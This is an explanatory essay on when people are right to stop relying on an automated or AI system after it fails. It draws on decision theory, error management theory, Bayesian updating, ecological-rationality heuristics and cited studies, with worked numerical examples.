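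Berger and colleagues compare advice-taking with what they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The tree was more accurate than advice-taking in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. People who received advice were too stubborn. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80 percent of the time. The second person in the tree sided with the AI in 71 percent of the disagreements where it was right, but overruled it in only 47 percent of those where it was wrong.

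This result depends on counting both kinds of error equally. The AI disagreed and was right in 21 percent of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13 percent. In 100 cases, people taking advice would wrongly reject the AI about 14 times and wrongly follow it fewer than 3 times. The tree would wrongly reject it about 6 times and wrongly follow it about 7 times. The tree makes fewer errors in total, about 13 compared with 16 or 17. But the people do less harm if wrongly following the AI is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, which doesn't require the error to be catastrophic.

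### Advisers that make more errors on purpose

Designers can make a system account for one kind of error costing more than another. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) simulated a doctor diagnosing heart disease, with a missed case costing three times as much as a false diagnosis. The doctor was right 95 percent of the time for most patients but detected the disease in only 60 percent of the younger patients who had it. The simulation paired her with one of two AI advisers, both of which accounted for the difference in costs. The conventional adviser commented on every patient. The other, TeamRules, considered where she tended to go wrong and how likely she was to accept a correction, and gave no advice when it predicted that advice would not help.

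TeamRules reduced the harm from wrong decisions by 0.122 units per patient, compared with 0.002 for the conventional adviser, where one false diagnosis counts as one unit. Yet the doctor made 17.6 percent more errors with TeamRules than on her own. Nearly all of them were false diagnoses of healthy patients, but she missed far fewer sick patients.

When TeamRules contradicted the doctor, its advice was correct only 35 percent of the time. A doctor who saw it fail about two times out of three might well switch it off. But almost all of this advice was to diagnose the disease, and because a missed case is worse than a false alarm here, a 25 percent chance of disease is enough to justify acting. She would be wrong to treat each failure as evidence of a bad system, since many of them resulted from avoiding worse errors. The advice helped with younger patients but did slightly more harm than good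 with older ones, whom she already diagnosed well.

This was a simulation with invented behaviour and no real doctors, and here Wolczynski and colleagues assumed that considering contradictory advice took no time. When they count that time as a cost elsewhere in the work, the conventional adviser often leaves the simulated expert worse off than working alone, sometimes even when the adviser is more accurate than the expert. A lopsided pattern of errors also doesn't prove that someone weighed the costs. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that the people responsible may never have considered the imbalance, or may have preferred the errors their supervisors were less likely to see.

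### Checking as a third option

A user who suspects a system can often check its output instead of abandoning it. Let v be the cost of a check and c the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the check finds. When she finds one, she turns to the fallback, whose expected cost, (1 − h) × C_H + k, can be written F. Relying with a check then costs

v + (1 − p) × [(1 − c) × C_A + c × F]

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model office work with the same parts. Workers can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result, redoing the task if they find an error.

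Suppose a system error costs 100 units and a fallback error costs 10, so that F is 1.5 and the threshold without checking is 98.5 percent. If a check costs 0.3 units and catches 90 percent of errors, relying on the system and checking its output is the best of the three options when the system is right between about 89 and 99.7 percent of the time. Below that range the user should do the task herself, and above it she should rely on the system without checking.

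Such a check also removes most of the difference in cost between the two mistakes. The bad system, which is right 80 percent of the time, costs her 18.5 units more than the fallback if she relies on it blindly, but only 1.07 more if she checks it. Giving up the good system, which she could have used with checks, costs her 1.14. She should therefore keep using the system, with checks, until the chance that it is bad passes about 52 percent, compared with 5 percent without checks. A user with a cheap and effective check has little reason to stop using a system after one failure.

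A poor check does little to resolve the dilemma. If it catches only half the errors, it is worthwhile only in a narrower range of reliability, between 97.6 and 99.4 percent. In general, checking is the best option for some level of reliability only if v is less than c × p* × F. Here, a check that catches 90 percent of errors has to cost less than 1.33 units, compared with 1.5 for doing the task without the system. One participant in a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues said something similar about agents, that if he or she had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

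The catch rate depends on how the user checks. *Alignment Debt* (2025) describes people comparing the output with sources they trust, asking other models or consulting local experts. These checks all take time and thought. Asking the same model to check itself takes little effort, but according to *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026), it cannot detect errors the model makes consistently. A second person is independent of the model but also makes many mistakes. In Berger and colleagues' tree, the second person was needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, and let more than half of the AI's disputed errors through. The second person also rejected 29 percent of the AI's correct answers in disputes, which the formula above doesn't account for.

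Checking an agent's work at the right moments can save time. Zhou and colleagues developed a model that places checks partway through a task by weighing the time each check takes against the work an undetected error would waste. In a test with 48 participants, these intermediate checks reduced the average time to complete a task by 13.54 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred them.

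Huang and colleagues find that a slight difference in how well people can check an AI's work can lead to a large difference in how they use it. In their model, a worker's expected payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks handed to the AI, so the best choice is always to hand over all of them or none. One worker may hand over everything and check it, while a colleague who is slightly worse at finding errors hands over everything and checks nothing. Neither worker is biased or mistaken about the AI. If the worker bears less of the harm from an error than the employer does, it can be rational for the worker to skip the check even when that is bad for the employer.

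### When advice replaces the user's own search

All of these comparisons assume that the fallback stays the same when the system is introduced. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, show how this assumption can fail even if the advice is never wrong. In their example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient whose condition is mild (30 percent of patients), severe (10 percent) or made worse by treatment (60 percent). Treatment is worth 1 unit in mild cases, 3 in severe cases and −3 in the rest. The doctor can investigate before deciding, but more informative investigation costs more.

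Without AI, she investigates at a cost of 0.244 units per patient and makes decisions worth 0.364, for a net value of 0.120. With an AI that identifies severe cases without error, she treats only those cases and stops investigating. Her decisions are then worth 0.3, about 17.6 percent less than before, because some patients with mild cases that her own tests would have identified go untreated. Once the AI has ruled out a severe condition, the benefit of finding mild cases no longer exceeds the cost of investigating.

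Whether this counts as harm depends on whether the doctor's effort matters. She is better off, since her net value rises from 0.120 to 0.3, but her patients as a group receive worse decisions. Chen and colleagues prove that free advice cannot make decisions worse when there are only two possible conditions, such as "ill" and "healthy". The proof assumes that the user updates her beliefs perfectly and chooses the best search for her own purposes. With three or more conditions, comparing the system's accuracy with the user's accuracy before it arrived can miss the loss. The relevant measure is how well she decides with the advice, because that includes the effect of whatever she no longer looks up.

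## Cautious action, distorted belief and steep updating

People may stop relying on a system after a failure for different reasons. Suppose three doctors stop using the same dictation program after it makes a mistake. Anna correctly estimates that it gets 98 percent of entries right, but she requires 98.5 percent because a wrong entry could harm a patient. Ben has seen the same record but thinks the program gets only 80 percent right. Carla thought it got 99 percent right until the mistake and now thinks it gets 70 percent right, although she has used it for so long that one mistake should barely change her estimate.

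Only Ben and Carla have misjudged the program, though all three might seem to an onlooker to have overreacted. Anna is taking cautious action. She has accurate beliefs about the program but demands strong evidence before relying on it. Ben has a distorted belief. Carla's error is steep updating, or changing an estimate by more than the new evidence warrants. Steep updating doesn't always produce a distorted belief, since someone who starts with far too high an opinion of a program can overreact to a mistake and still end up closer to the truth.

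### What unequal costs can justify

McKay and Efferson argue that error management theorists have not clearly distinguished biased behaviour from biased belief. They call behaviour biased when a person makes one kind of error more often than another, and beliefs biased when they depart systematically from those of someone who applies Bayes' theorem to the available evidence. Their example is the actor George Clooney deciding whether to approach women in a bar. If a missed opportunity is 99 times as bad for him as a slap in the face, he should approach any woman who has more than a 1 percent chance of being interested. If he knows that exactly 2 percent are interested, he will approach all of them and 98 percent will slap him, even though his estimate of his chances was exactly right.

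Expected utility theory is enough to explain Clooney's and Anna's behaviour, but Ben's belief is harder to defend. Haselton and Nettle point out that people listening to an approaching object tend to expect it to arrive sooner than it does, and that being ready too early is safer than being ready too late. McKay and Efferson reply that an accurate estimate would be better still, because the listener could decide separately how early to get ready. An early estimate is an advantage only if something prevents the listener from forming an accurate one.

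The example of the costly system error shows how a distorted belief can both help and harm. There, an error by the system cost 100 units and the fallback cost 1.5 units per case, so the reliance threshold was 98.5 percent. Suppose a user wrongly thinks an error costs only 10 units, but also believes that the system fails ten times as often as it does. Her two mistakes cancel out, and she relies on the system exactly when she should. If she then learns the true cost of an error but keeps her belief about the failure rate, she will rely on the system only if its true reliability is above 99.85 percent. If she takes the same belief to a task where an error does cost 10 units, she will reject a system that is right 97 percent of the time, because she thinks it is right only 70 percent of the time. Using the fallback instead costs her an extra 1.2 units per case.

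Someone who can estimate reliability and weigh the costs therefore gains nothing from a distorted belief, and risks counting the same cost twice. McKay and Efferson conclude that the theory needs a further premise, which Haselton and Nettle do not mention, that some constraint kept natural selection from producing accurate beliefs. The constraint could be that the brain uses the same general machinery for many tasks, so that improving its performance at one makes it worse at another. But evolutionary psychologists usually describe the mind as a set of specialised parts, which would make such trade-offs less likely. Alternatively, the circuitry for accurate inference might use too much energy or tissue. McKay and Efferson leave others to find out whether either explanation is true.

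The argument also applies to Carla, although it was not originally about machines. Bayes' theorem determines how far one failure should move an estimate, so updating more steeply than that needs the same extra premise as a distorted belief.

### The reply from error management theorists

Johnson and colleagues, who include Haselton, accept much of this criticism. They agree that a person who could accurately estimate how likely and how harmful each error is could manage errors through what they call cautious-action policies. For example, a pedestrian might always look before crossing because being hit by a car would be so much worse than wasting a few seconds. But they doubt that people can usually make such estimates, because doing so takes a lot of information and mental work, and people may not notice some of their errors.

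They add four reasons why evolution might have produced a biased belief instead of a cautious policy. A bias might have used fewer biological resources, allowed faster responses, or been easier to build from existing brain machinery. It might also have been an improvement that selection could reach in small steps, while a better solution would have required generations of worse performance first. They cite a model of overconfidence in which biased competitors make the same choices as fully informed rational ones who add a premium for risk. The biased competitors need much less information, which is an advantage if information is hard to get.

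These are plausible constraints, but listing them does not show that any of them shaped a particular bias. Johnson and colleagues also cite evidence that people are poor at applying Bayes' theorem. But people could misapply it in either direction, and the theory requires their errors to tend towards the less harmful mistake.

In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, from the same journal issue, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) also found recent evolutionary proposals lacking. They distinguish cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from outcome biases, which are suboptimal. The user whose two mistakes cancel out is an example of the first, since her belief is wrong but leads to the best choices. Marshall and colleagues suggest that a proper theory might require studying how the mechanisms behind behaviour evolved and what limits they impose. They also warn that evidence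 is hard to collect because a cognitive bias is part of an individual's subjective experience.

The constraint is stronger for some users of automation than for others. A pilot with three seconds to respond to a warning has no time to estimate a failure rate, so a crude suspicion may serve her better than an attempt at calculation. An office worker with a log of last year's errors can estimate the rate, so she can't justify relying on suspicion in the same way. Her employer could also remove the constraint by publishing the error rate and the consequences of each kind of error, which nobody could do for an animal looking at a shape in the grass.

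### How a small revision can end all reliance

Suppose a user estimates a system's reliability as the share of cases it has got right, which so far is 99 out of 100. After one more failure, the share is 99 out of 101, or about 98.0 percent. Her estimate has dropped by less than one percentage point, as the record warrants. But if her reliance threshold is 98.5 percent, she should now stop relying on the system. An observer who saw her go from complete reliance to none after a single failure might conclude that she had panicked.

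The failure could even be the first she has seen. If she starts out thinking every level of reliability is equally likely and then sees 98 successes in a row, the chance of another success is 99/100 by Bayes' theorem. A failure on the next case lowers that chance to 99/101.

A success would have raised her estimate from 99/100 to 100/101, or about 0.01 percentage points, so she reacts 99 times as strongly to a failure as to a success. Yet she isn't biased, because she also expects successes to be 99 times as common, so the expected changes cancel out. It would take 33 successes in a row to bring her estimate back above 98.5 percent. Trust that falls quickly and recovers slowly therefore doesn't prove bias, because an accurate estimate of a very reliable system behaves the same way.

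The example works because the record is short and the estimate is close to the threshold. If the system had got 990 of 1,000 cases right, it would take six failures in a row to push the estimate below 98.5 percent. With the original record of 99 out of 100 but a threshold of 85 percent, it would take 17 failures in a row.

A much larger drop can also be correct. Suppose another user thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the system is a good one, which is right 99.5 percent of the time, and a 5 percent chance that it is a bad one, which is right 90 percent of the time. She also expects it to be right about 99 percent of the time. But a bad system is 20 times as likely to fail, so by Bayes' theorem one failure raises the chance that she has a bad one from 5 to 51 percent. Her estimate of the system's reliability should then fall to 94.6 percent. To tell whether a user has updated too steeply,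 we need to know what she believed beforehand.

McKay and Efferson therefore want experiments in which accurate and distorted beliefs lead to different choices. They discuss a study by Wilke and Barrett in which people predicted hits and misses in a random sequence. Most participants guessed as though hits came in streaks, but every way of guessing earned the same amount on average, so even someone who knew the sequence was random had no reason to guess differently. McKay and Efferson propose tossing two coins in turn, one biased towards heads and the other towards tails, so that anyone who bets on streaks will lose money. A similar test for automation would show everyone the same record and vary how serious an error would be. If the threshold were 95 percent, a user whose estimate had fallen to 98 percent would carry on, while Carla would still quit. Asking users for their estimates before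 and after the failure would help distinguish Carla from Ben.

### Stated costs and an evolved bias in the laboratory

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, compared the effect of costs that people know about with the effect of a bias in how they interpret evidence. Their model shows how strong such a bias must be to mislead someone who keeps learning. Suppose the world is either safe or dangerous, and a person thinks that each signal she receives, a warning or an all-clear, is right with probability *q*. If she puts the chance of danger at *p*, she expects a warning with probability (1 − *q*) + *p*(2*q* − 1). In a safe world, her bias makes her perceive warnings with probability (1 − *q*) + α, where α is the share of extra warnings. Her belief in danger grows on average when she perceives more warnings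 than she expected, which means that

*p* < α / (2*q* − 1)

If she thinks signals are right 60 percent of the time and α is at least 0.2, her belief in a danger that doesn't exist keeps growing, however strong it already is. If she thinks signals are right 90 percent of the time and α is 0.1, her belief in danger grows only while it is below 1/8, and above that the evidence lowers it. She never feels completely safe, but the bias doesn't convince her that she is in danger either. Efferson and colleagues describe 0.1 as the largest bias possible in this case, but their definition allows α to reach 0.9, and a bias of 0.8 or more would always push her belief in the wrong direction.

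The experiment had 670 participants at the University of Zurich, most of whom guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. A die roll determined the state, with a one-in-three chance of red. Before guessing, each participant received a private signal that was right 60 percent of the time. In some sessions, a right guess earned three Swiss francs and a wrong one lost three. In others, the amounts rose to six francs when the state was red, so missing red cost twice as much as missing blue. Participants knew the payments and the odds.

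Doubling the cost of missing red raised the share of red guesses from 16.9 to 58.8 percent. People with accurate beliefs would change their guesses by about this much. A red signal raises the chance of red from 33 to 43 percent, and a blue signal lowers it to 25 percent. When both errors cost the same, people who act only on their own signal should always guess blue. When missing red costs twice as much, a chance above 33 percent is enough to justify guessing red, so they should do so whenever they see a red signal, which happens about 47 percent of the time. They would still think blue was more likely when they guessed red, just as Anna stops using a program she thinks is nearly always right.

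Participants guessed red more often than this in both conditions. The experiment recorded their guesses but not their beliefs, so the excess could have come from careless choices, from the influence of other people or from some distortion.

Efferson and colleagues also tried to trigger an evolved bias called hyperactive agency detection. According to this hypothesis, our ancestors did better to imagine hidden enemies than to overlook real ones, so people now tend to see someone's intentions behind chance events. In half of the treatments, the instructions for the red state replaced neutral phrases such as "Your income falls" with "We will punish you". The change had no detectable effect on guesses. The researchers acknowledge that people may still have the bias and that a few words on a screen may have been too weak to activate it. The result does show that unequal costs can change behaviour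 a great deal without such a prompt.

Some participants could also see earlier participants' guesses. This did not reliably change the average share of red guesses, but when the costs were unequal, it led some groups to settle mostly on red and others mostly on blue. Two offices with the same software and costs could diverge in the same way, with one abandoning the software because its first few users did.

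None of the participants relied on a machine or saw one fail. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that people adjust their choices to costs, but it doesn't show whether users give up on a system for that reason.

### Response times and advice about X-rays

Researchers can learn something about how people make a decision from how long it takes. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025), van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues showed people X-rays with advice on whether a bone was broken. A label attributed the advice to an AI or to humans, described as other participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. In each experiment, 46 participants recruited online pressed a key to agree or disagree with the advice.

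The researchers then fitted a model that treats each decision as a race between evidence for agreeing and evidence for disagreeing. The two build up separately, and whichever reaches its threshold first determines the answer. If people took the evidence less seriously when the advice came from an AI, the evidence should build up more slowly. If they were more cautious, the thresholds should be higher. If they were simply inclined to reject the AI, evidence for disagreeing should start closer to its threshold.

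People took longer to respond to AI advice than to human advice, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. In the model, higher thresholds explained the delay, and evidence built up at about the same estimated speed for both sources. In the first experiment, the threshold for agreeing with correct advice was 3.51 units for human advice and 3.90 for AI advice. The threshold for disagreeing with correct advice was also higher for the AI, at 3.83 compared with 3.68. Van Maanen and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion reflects extra caution and not a lower opinion of the AI's reliability, which would make these participants more like Anna than Ben.

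However, a higher threshold in this model means needing more evidence before either accepting or rejecting advice, whereas a higher reliance threshold means accepting less advice. These participants mostly needed more evidence, so they took longer to decide but often reached the same answer. In the first experiment, they agreed with the AI about as often as with humans. In the second, when the advice correctly reported no fracture, they agreed with the AI 88 percent of the time and with radiologists 92 percent of the time.

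The evidence for higher thresholds is also weaker in the second experiment. The estimated probability of a higher threshold for AI advice was 70 to 83 percent in three of four comparisons but only 31 percent in the fourth. Participants' general readiness to agree with advice, whatever its source, was 5 to 30 times as large as the difference between AI and human advice. The best-fitting models also allowed the thresholds to depend on whether the advice was right, which participants could not know before looking at the image, so the estimates must reflect something besides a level of caution chosen in advance.

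Van Maanen and colleagues did not ask participants how reliable they thought the AI was. They suggest that people may have been more cautious because they were less certain of its accuracy, which would make belief part of the explanation. In the first experiment, a coding error also made the AI advice slightly less accurate than the human advice (64 versus 67 percent correct). Most importantly, neither experiment varied how serious the consequences of an error were or tested how people responded to a failure. The results are consistent with cautious action, but they can't show that unequal consequences caused the caution or that a failure would increase it.

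### Where an inherited distrust of machines could come from

The evolutionary version of error management theory has a further problem with automation because our ancestors had none. If people have an inherited tendency to abandon machines that fail, it must have evolved in response to something else. Johnson and colleagues allow for this, noting that a bias from one area of life may become active in another, as when loyalties that evolved in small groups make cooperation harder in large societies. But we'd need to know which older problem a failing machine reminds people of to predict how they will treat it.

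People should be quick to give up on machines if they respond to them as they do to physical hazards, just as animals avoid a food that once made them sick. The prediction is much less clear if they respond to machines as they do to other people. The social exchange heuristic favours cooperation, and even within courtship Haselton and Buss predicted doubt in women and overconfidence in men. A machine could also trigger the illusion of control, in which case a user whose fallback is her own judgement might prefer that judgement because she overrates her abilities, whatever she thinks of the machine.

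With so many possible sources, researchers could easily find one that fits whatever users did. They could guard against this by presenting the same software as a tool to one group and as a colleague to another, and predicting in advance how each group would react to a failure.

Even if researchers identified the right source of the reaction, its strength would still reflect how much harm errors did in the ancient past. It could be too strong for a navigation app that occasionally adds ten minutes to a journey, and too weak for a control system whose next failure could kill hundreds of people.

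Inheriting a suspicious starting point would affect people differently from inheriting a distorted way of interpreting evidence. McKay and Efferson point out that people might be born with certain expectations and still learn accurately from experience. Suppose a user begins as wary as if she had already seen a system fail in five cases out of ten. After she has watched it get 990 of 1,000 cases right, her estimate will be 98.5 percent, compared with 99 percent on the record alone. Her initial suspicion could make her quit early, but it would fade if she stayed. The model by Efferson and colleagues implies that a distortion in how she interprets evidence would instead always keep her beliefs some distance from the truth. Efferson and colleagues suggest looking for such distortions where people's beliefs should already be almost accurate. For automation, that would mean studying people who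 have watched a very reliable system for years and still expect it to fail more often than it does.

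## Ecological rationality: when "stop after a failure" is a good rule

A user who has neither a log of past errors nor the time to study one can still follow a simple rule. One such rule, the one-failure rule, is to permanently stop relying on a system after its first failure. It determines what the user does, regardless of how reliable she believes the system is. Researchers who study ecological rationality ask when such rules succeed. Their work could support a defence of distrust that doesn't depend on evolution, but only for someone who can describe the systems she is likely to encounter.

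### Why ignoring information can help

In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people can't make decisions the way economic theory assumed, by listing every possible outcome and giving each a value and a probability. He thought they settle for options that are good enough, and that regularities in their surroundings often let them do this with simple methods. Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists later built a research programme on this idea. It focuses on heuristics, which are strategies that ignore some of the available information. According to *Studies in Ecological Rationality* (Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2022), a heuristic's success depends on how well it fits the environment, so no heuristic is rational or irrational in itself.

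Wübben and von Wangenheim found in 2008 that experienced managers gave up on any customer who had bought nothing for nine months. This rule predicted who would buy again better than a statistical model that used more of each customer's purchase record.

Statistics can explain how ignoring data might improve a prediction. The average squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

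Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample of data to the next, and noise is whatever nobody could have predicted. A complex method usually has less bias than a simple one, but it can have so much more variance that it does worse overall.

Suppose a system fails 1 percent of the time and a user has tried it on 20 cases. If she estimates the failure rate from the share of failures she has seen, she will be right on average, but any one estimate will typically be off by about 2.2 percentage points. A colleague who ignores the record and always assumes a failure rate of 3 percent will be off by 2 points every time, which is slightly better. After about 25 cases, her record becomes the better guide. If the system instead fails 20 percent of the time, his guess is off by 17 points, while her estimate from 20 cases is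 typically off by 9.

His guess is therefore a good heuristic among reliable systems with short records and a bad one elsewhere. We can't defend a habit by calling it a heuristic unless we specify the environment. Todd and Brighton (2015), in *Building the Theory of Ecological Rationality*, describe two ways to match heuristics to environments. Researchers can start with steps people could plausibly do in their heads and combine them into rules for particular environments. Or they can start with the statistical problem and simplify a complex method until it copes better with uncertainty.

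The one-failure rule has only some of the advantages of a simple heuristic. A user who follows it doesn't have to estimate how many systems are bad or how often they fail, so she can't get these figures wrong. But heuristics that beat complex models often do so because they are insensitive to chance variation in a particular sample, and the one-failure rule is extremely sensitive to it. One user may abandon a system that failed on her third try while a luckier colleague uses the same system for years.

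*A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (Burton, Stein and Jensen, 2020) sorts the causes and solutions proposed in 61 articles, published between 1950 and 2018, into five themes, including "divergent rationalities". Burton had described such a divergence in The Decision Lab's *Algorithms for Simpler Decision-Making (2/2)* (2018). He argued that designers build algorithms for a world of risk, where they can calculate the probabilities, while people use heuristics suited to a world of uncertainty, where nobody can. The algorithm then presents a finished calculation that the user can only accept or reject. Burton proposed algorithms that work through a few simple steps with the user.

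This may explain why people find algorithmic advice hard to use, but it doesn't show that they are right to reject it. The model in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues also had to predict how real students would do, and it still beat the participants. To defend quitting after a failure, one has to compare it with the user's other options in the same environment.

### Three rules over 200 uses

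This invented environment is simple enough to work out in full. Ninety percent of systems are good and fail 1 percent of the time. The other 10 percent are bad and fail 20 percent of the time. A user who can't tell them apart has 200 tasks to do. On average, each use of a good system gains her *g* compared with the fallback, and each use of a bad one loses her *L*. Both figures include the harm from failures.

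Let *f* be the system's failure rate. Under the one-failure rule, the user gets past her first *k* uses only if all of them go well, which has probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. Adding up these probabilities gives the average number of times she uses the system, including the time it fails:

1 + (1 − *f*) + (1 − *f*)² + … + (1 − *f*)^199 = [1 − (1 − *f*)^200] / *f*

This comes to 86.6 uses of a good system and 5 of a bad one. A user who waits for a second failure also carries on after exactly one, which raises the average to

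2 × [1 − (1 − *f*)^200] / *f* − 200 × (1 − *f*)^199

or 146.1 uses of a good system and 10 of a bad one. Weighting the good systems by 0.9 and the bad ones by 0.1 gives the average gain from each rule.

| Rule | Uses of a good system | Uses of a bad system | Average gain over the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 200 | 200 | 180*g* − 20*L* |
| Stop after two failures | 146.1 | 10 | 131.5*g* − *L* |
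| Stop after one failure | 86.6 | 5 | 77.9*g* − 0.5*L* |

The one-failure rule beats never stopping when 77.9*g* − 0.5*L* is greater than 180*g* − 20*L*. Rearranging gives 19.5*L* > 102.1*g*, so *L* has to exceed about 5.2*g*. This is the simplest version of the adaptive case for distrust. If misplaced trust does ten times as much harm per use as misplaced distrust, a user who quits at the first failure does better than one who never quits, even though she will abandon most of the good systems she tries.

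But never stopping is an easy rule to beat, and the two-failure rule does so as soon as *L* exceeds about 2.6*g*. The one-failure rule beats the two-failure rule only when 0.5*L* > 53.6*g*, so *L* must exceed about 107*g*. The threshold is this high because tolerating one failure gives the user almost 60 more uses of a good system and only five more of a bad one, and good systems are nine times as common.

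The user could also refuse to try any system, which gains and loses nothing. Once *L* exceeds about 156*g*, the one-failure rule does worse than refusing, because even five uses of a bad system are too many. The one-failure rule is therefore the best of the four policies only when *L* is between 107 and 156 times *g*.

That range is narrower than it sounds, because *g* and *L* both depend on how much time a failure wastes. Suppose each success saves one minute and each failure wastes *X* minutes. Then *g* is 0.99 − 0.01*X* and *L* is 0.2*X* − 0.8. If a failure wastes half an hour, *L* is about 7.5 times *g*. Over 200 uses, never stopping then saves an average of 20 minutes, stopping after one failure saves 51, after two 86, and after five 110. The one-failure rule is the best of these four policies only when a failure wastes between about 84 and 88 minutes, and then it saves less than four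 minutes in total.

### When one failure is enough

The number of uses makes a large difference.

| Number of uses | One-failure rule beats never stopping if *L* exceeds | One-failure rule beats two-failure rule if *L* exceeds | One-failure rule does worse than the fallback if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1*g* | 3.3*g* | 33*g* |
| 50 | 2.1*g* | 16*g* | 71*g* |
| 200 | 5.2*g* | 107*g* | 156*g* |
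| 1,000 | 8.1*g* | 180*g* | 180*g* |

With only 20 uses, the one-failure rule is the best of the four policies whenever a failure loses the user between about 17 and 63 minutes. A good system has only an 18 percent chance of failing at least once in 20 uses, and a user who wrongly gives it up loses few remaining uses. With 1,000 uses, the rule is almost never the best, however much time a failure takes. A traveller trying an unfamiliar translation app on a weekend trip therefore has a better reason to quit after one bad failure than an office that will use the same app every day for years.

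The rule also works better when good systems hardly ever fail, because a first failure is then strong evidence of a bad system. If good systems fail once in 10,000 uses instead of once in 100, *L* needs to exceed only 3.5*g* for the one-failure rule to beat the two-failure rule over 200 uses. Many safety devices are supposed to be this reliable, but a language model that drafts emails is not, so a user who abandons either one after a single failure is misapplying the rule to the language model.

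A count of failures also leaves out when they happened. If the system fails on its first use, the chance that it is bad rises from 10 to 69 percent. If it first fails after 20 successes, the chance is only 3 percent, because a bad system would very probably have failed sooner. A user can account for this without much calculation by putting each system on probation. She quits if it fails in its first 20 uses, and otherwise keeps it for all 200. On average she gets 165.4 uses out of a good system and 7.0 out of a bad one, for a gain of 148.9*g* − 0.7*L*.

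Probation beats the two-failure rule for any value of *L*. It also beats the one-failure rule unless *L* exceeds about 352*g*, when neither of these two rules is worth trying. Probation is still a heuristic, because the user ignores everything after the 20th use, and this makes it risky if a good system can turn into a bad one.

### What a user stops learning when she stops relying

If *L* is 20*g* and one system in ten is bad, a user who follows the one-failure rule would gain an average of 67.9*g* over 200 uses. The earlier comparison of gains and losses implied that she should never start, because she should rely on a system only while the chance that it is bad is below *g*/(*g* + *L*), which here is just under 5 percent. That limit is correct for a single decision, but it doesn't account for what she learns from each use. A bad system usually fails within a few uses, and she can then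 get rid of it, while a good one can remain useful for a long time.

Quitting ends this learning. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March, who study how organisations learn, named this problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. People who repeat what went well and avoid what went badly soon correct an opinion that is too high, because they keep testing it, but they may never correct one that is too low.

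In the 200-use example, a user who follows the one-failure rule and tries 100 systems will abandon all ten bad ones and about 78 of the 90 good ones, so almost nine in ten of the systems she rejects are good. Her records will also overstate how often good systems fail, because she stops counting just after a failure. If a system fails on its fifth use, she records one failure in five uses. Good systems fail 1 percent of the time, but their average failure rate in her records is about 4.6 percent. Even if she notes every result correctly, she could conclude that good systems fail more than four times as often as they do.

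Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning found a similar pattern in trust between people. They showed participants short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one in a game for money. Participants underestimated how many of the strangers were trustworthy. Those who learned what every stranger had done became less cynical than those who found out only about the strangers they had chosen to trust. The second group could learn from betrayals, but couldn't find out that someone they had turned down would have been honest.

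Even a user who never switches a system off may get one-sided feedback. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a decision-maker, such as a doctor, who supervises a machine that recommends whether to act, for example by doing a biopsy. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she acts, so her opinion of it stays the same when she doesn't.

This can mislead her. Suppose a better machine flags 90 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones, while a worse machine flags 80 percent of ill patients and 20 percent of healthy ones. A correct flag is only 1.125 times as likely to come from the better machine, while a false alarm is twice as likely to come from the worse one, so it takes about six correct flags to make up for one false alarm. If the doctor has the better machine and follows it for 100 patients, 20 of whom are ill, she will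 see about 18 correct flags and 8 false alarms, and her trust will fall. She never finds out that the machine was also right to leave 72 healthy patients alone and that it missed two ill ones, which together would have tipped the evidence in its favour.

When her trust falls far enough, she goes back to her own judgement. She still sees the machine's recommendations, and comparing them with the results for the patients she biopsies raises her trust again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if few enough cases need action, this cycle never ends, and she goes on doubting a machine that is better. With the numbers above, this happens if 39 percent of patients or fewer are ill.

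The same gap in feedback can also make her trust a machine too much, although the hot stove effect might suggest that one-sided feedback always makes people too cautious. If she has the worse machine and 70 of her 100 patients are ill, she will see about 56 correct flags and only 6 false alarms if she follows it, so her trust will rise. With these numbers, when more than about 60 percent of patients are ill, she may become permanently convinced that the worse machine is the better one.

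*Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary of the research by the business school ESMT Berlin, concludes that people who keep overruling a machine may lack information rather than inherently mistrust machines. The doctor in the model is better placed than a user who has switched a system off, because she still sees the machine's advice and can change her mind.

### Cautious use can produce more failures

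How well many AI systems work depends partly on what the user puts in. Syharat, Zaghi and Motaref (2026), in *The guarded engagement loop*, describe how this could make suspicion self-fulfilling. A user who worries about privacy or about what colleagues will think may tell a language model very little about her task and give up after one weak answer. The model does worse because it lacks context. She takes the poor answer as proof that it is unreliable and tells it even less next time.

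Suppose a good system normally fails 1 percent of the time, but 5 percent of the time when the user withholds context. Withholding context then raises its chance of failing at least once in 20 uses from 18 to 64 percent. It also makes each failure weaker evidence that the system is bad. If bad systems still fail 20 percent of the time, a failure on the first use should raise the probability that the system is bad from 10 percent to 31 percent, not to 69 percent. A user who forgets how little she told the system will overreact even if she updates correctly in every other way.

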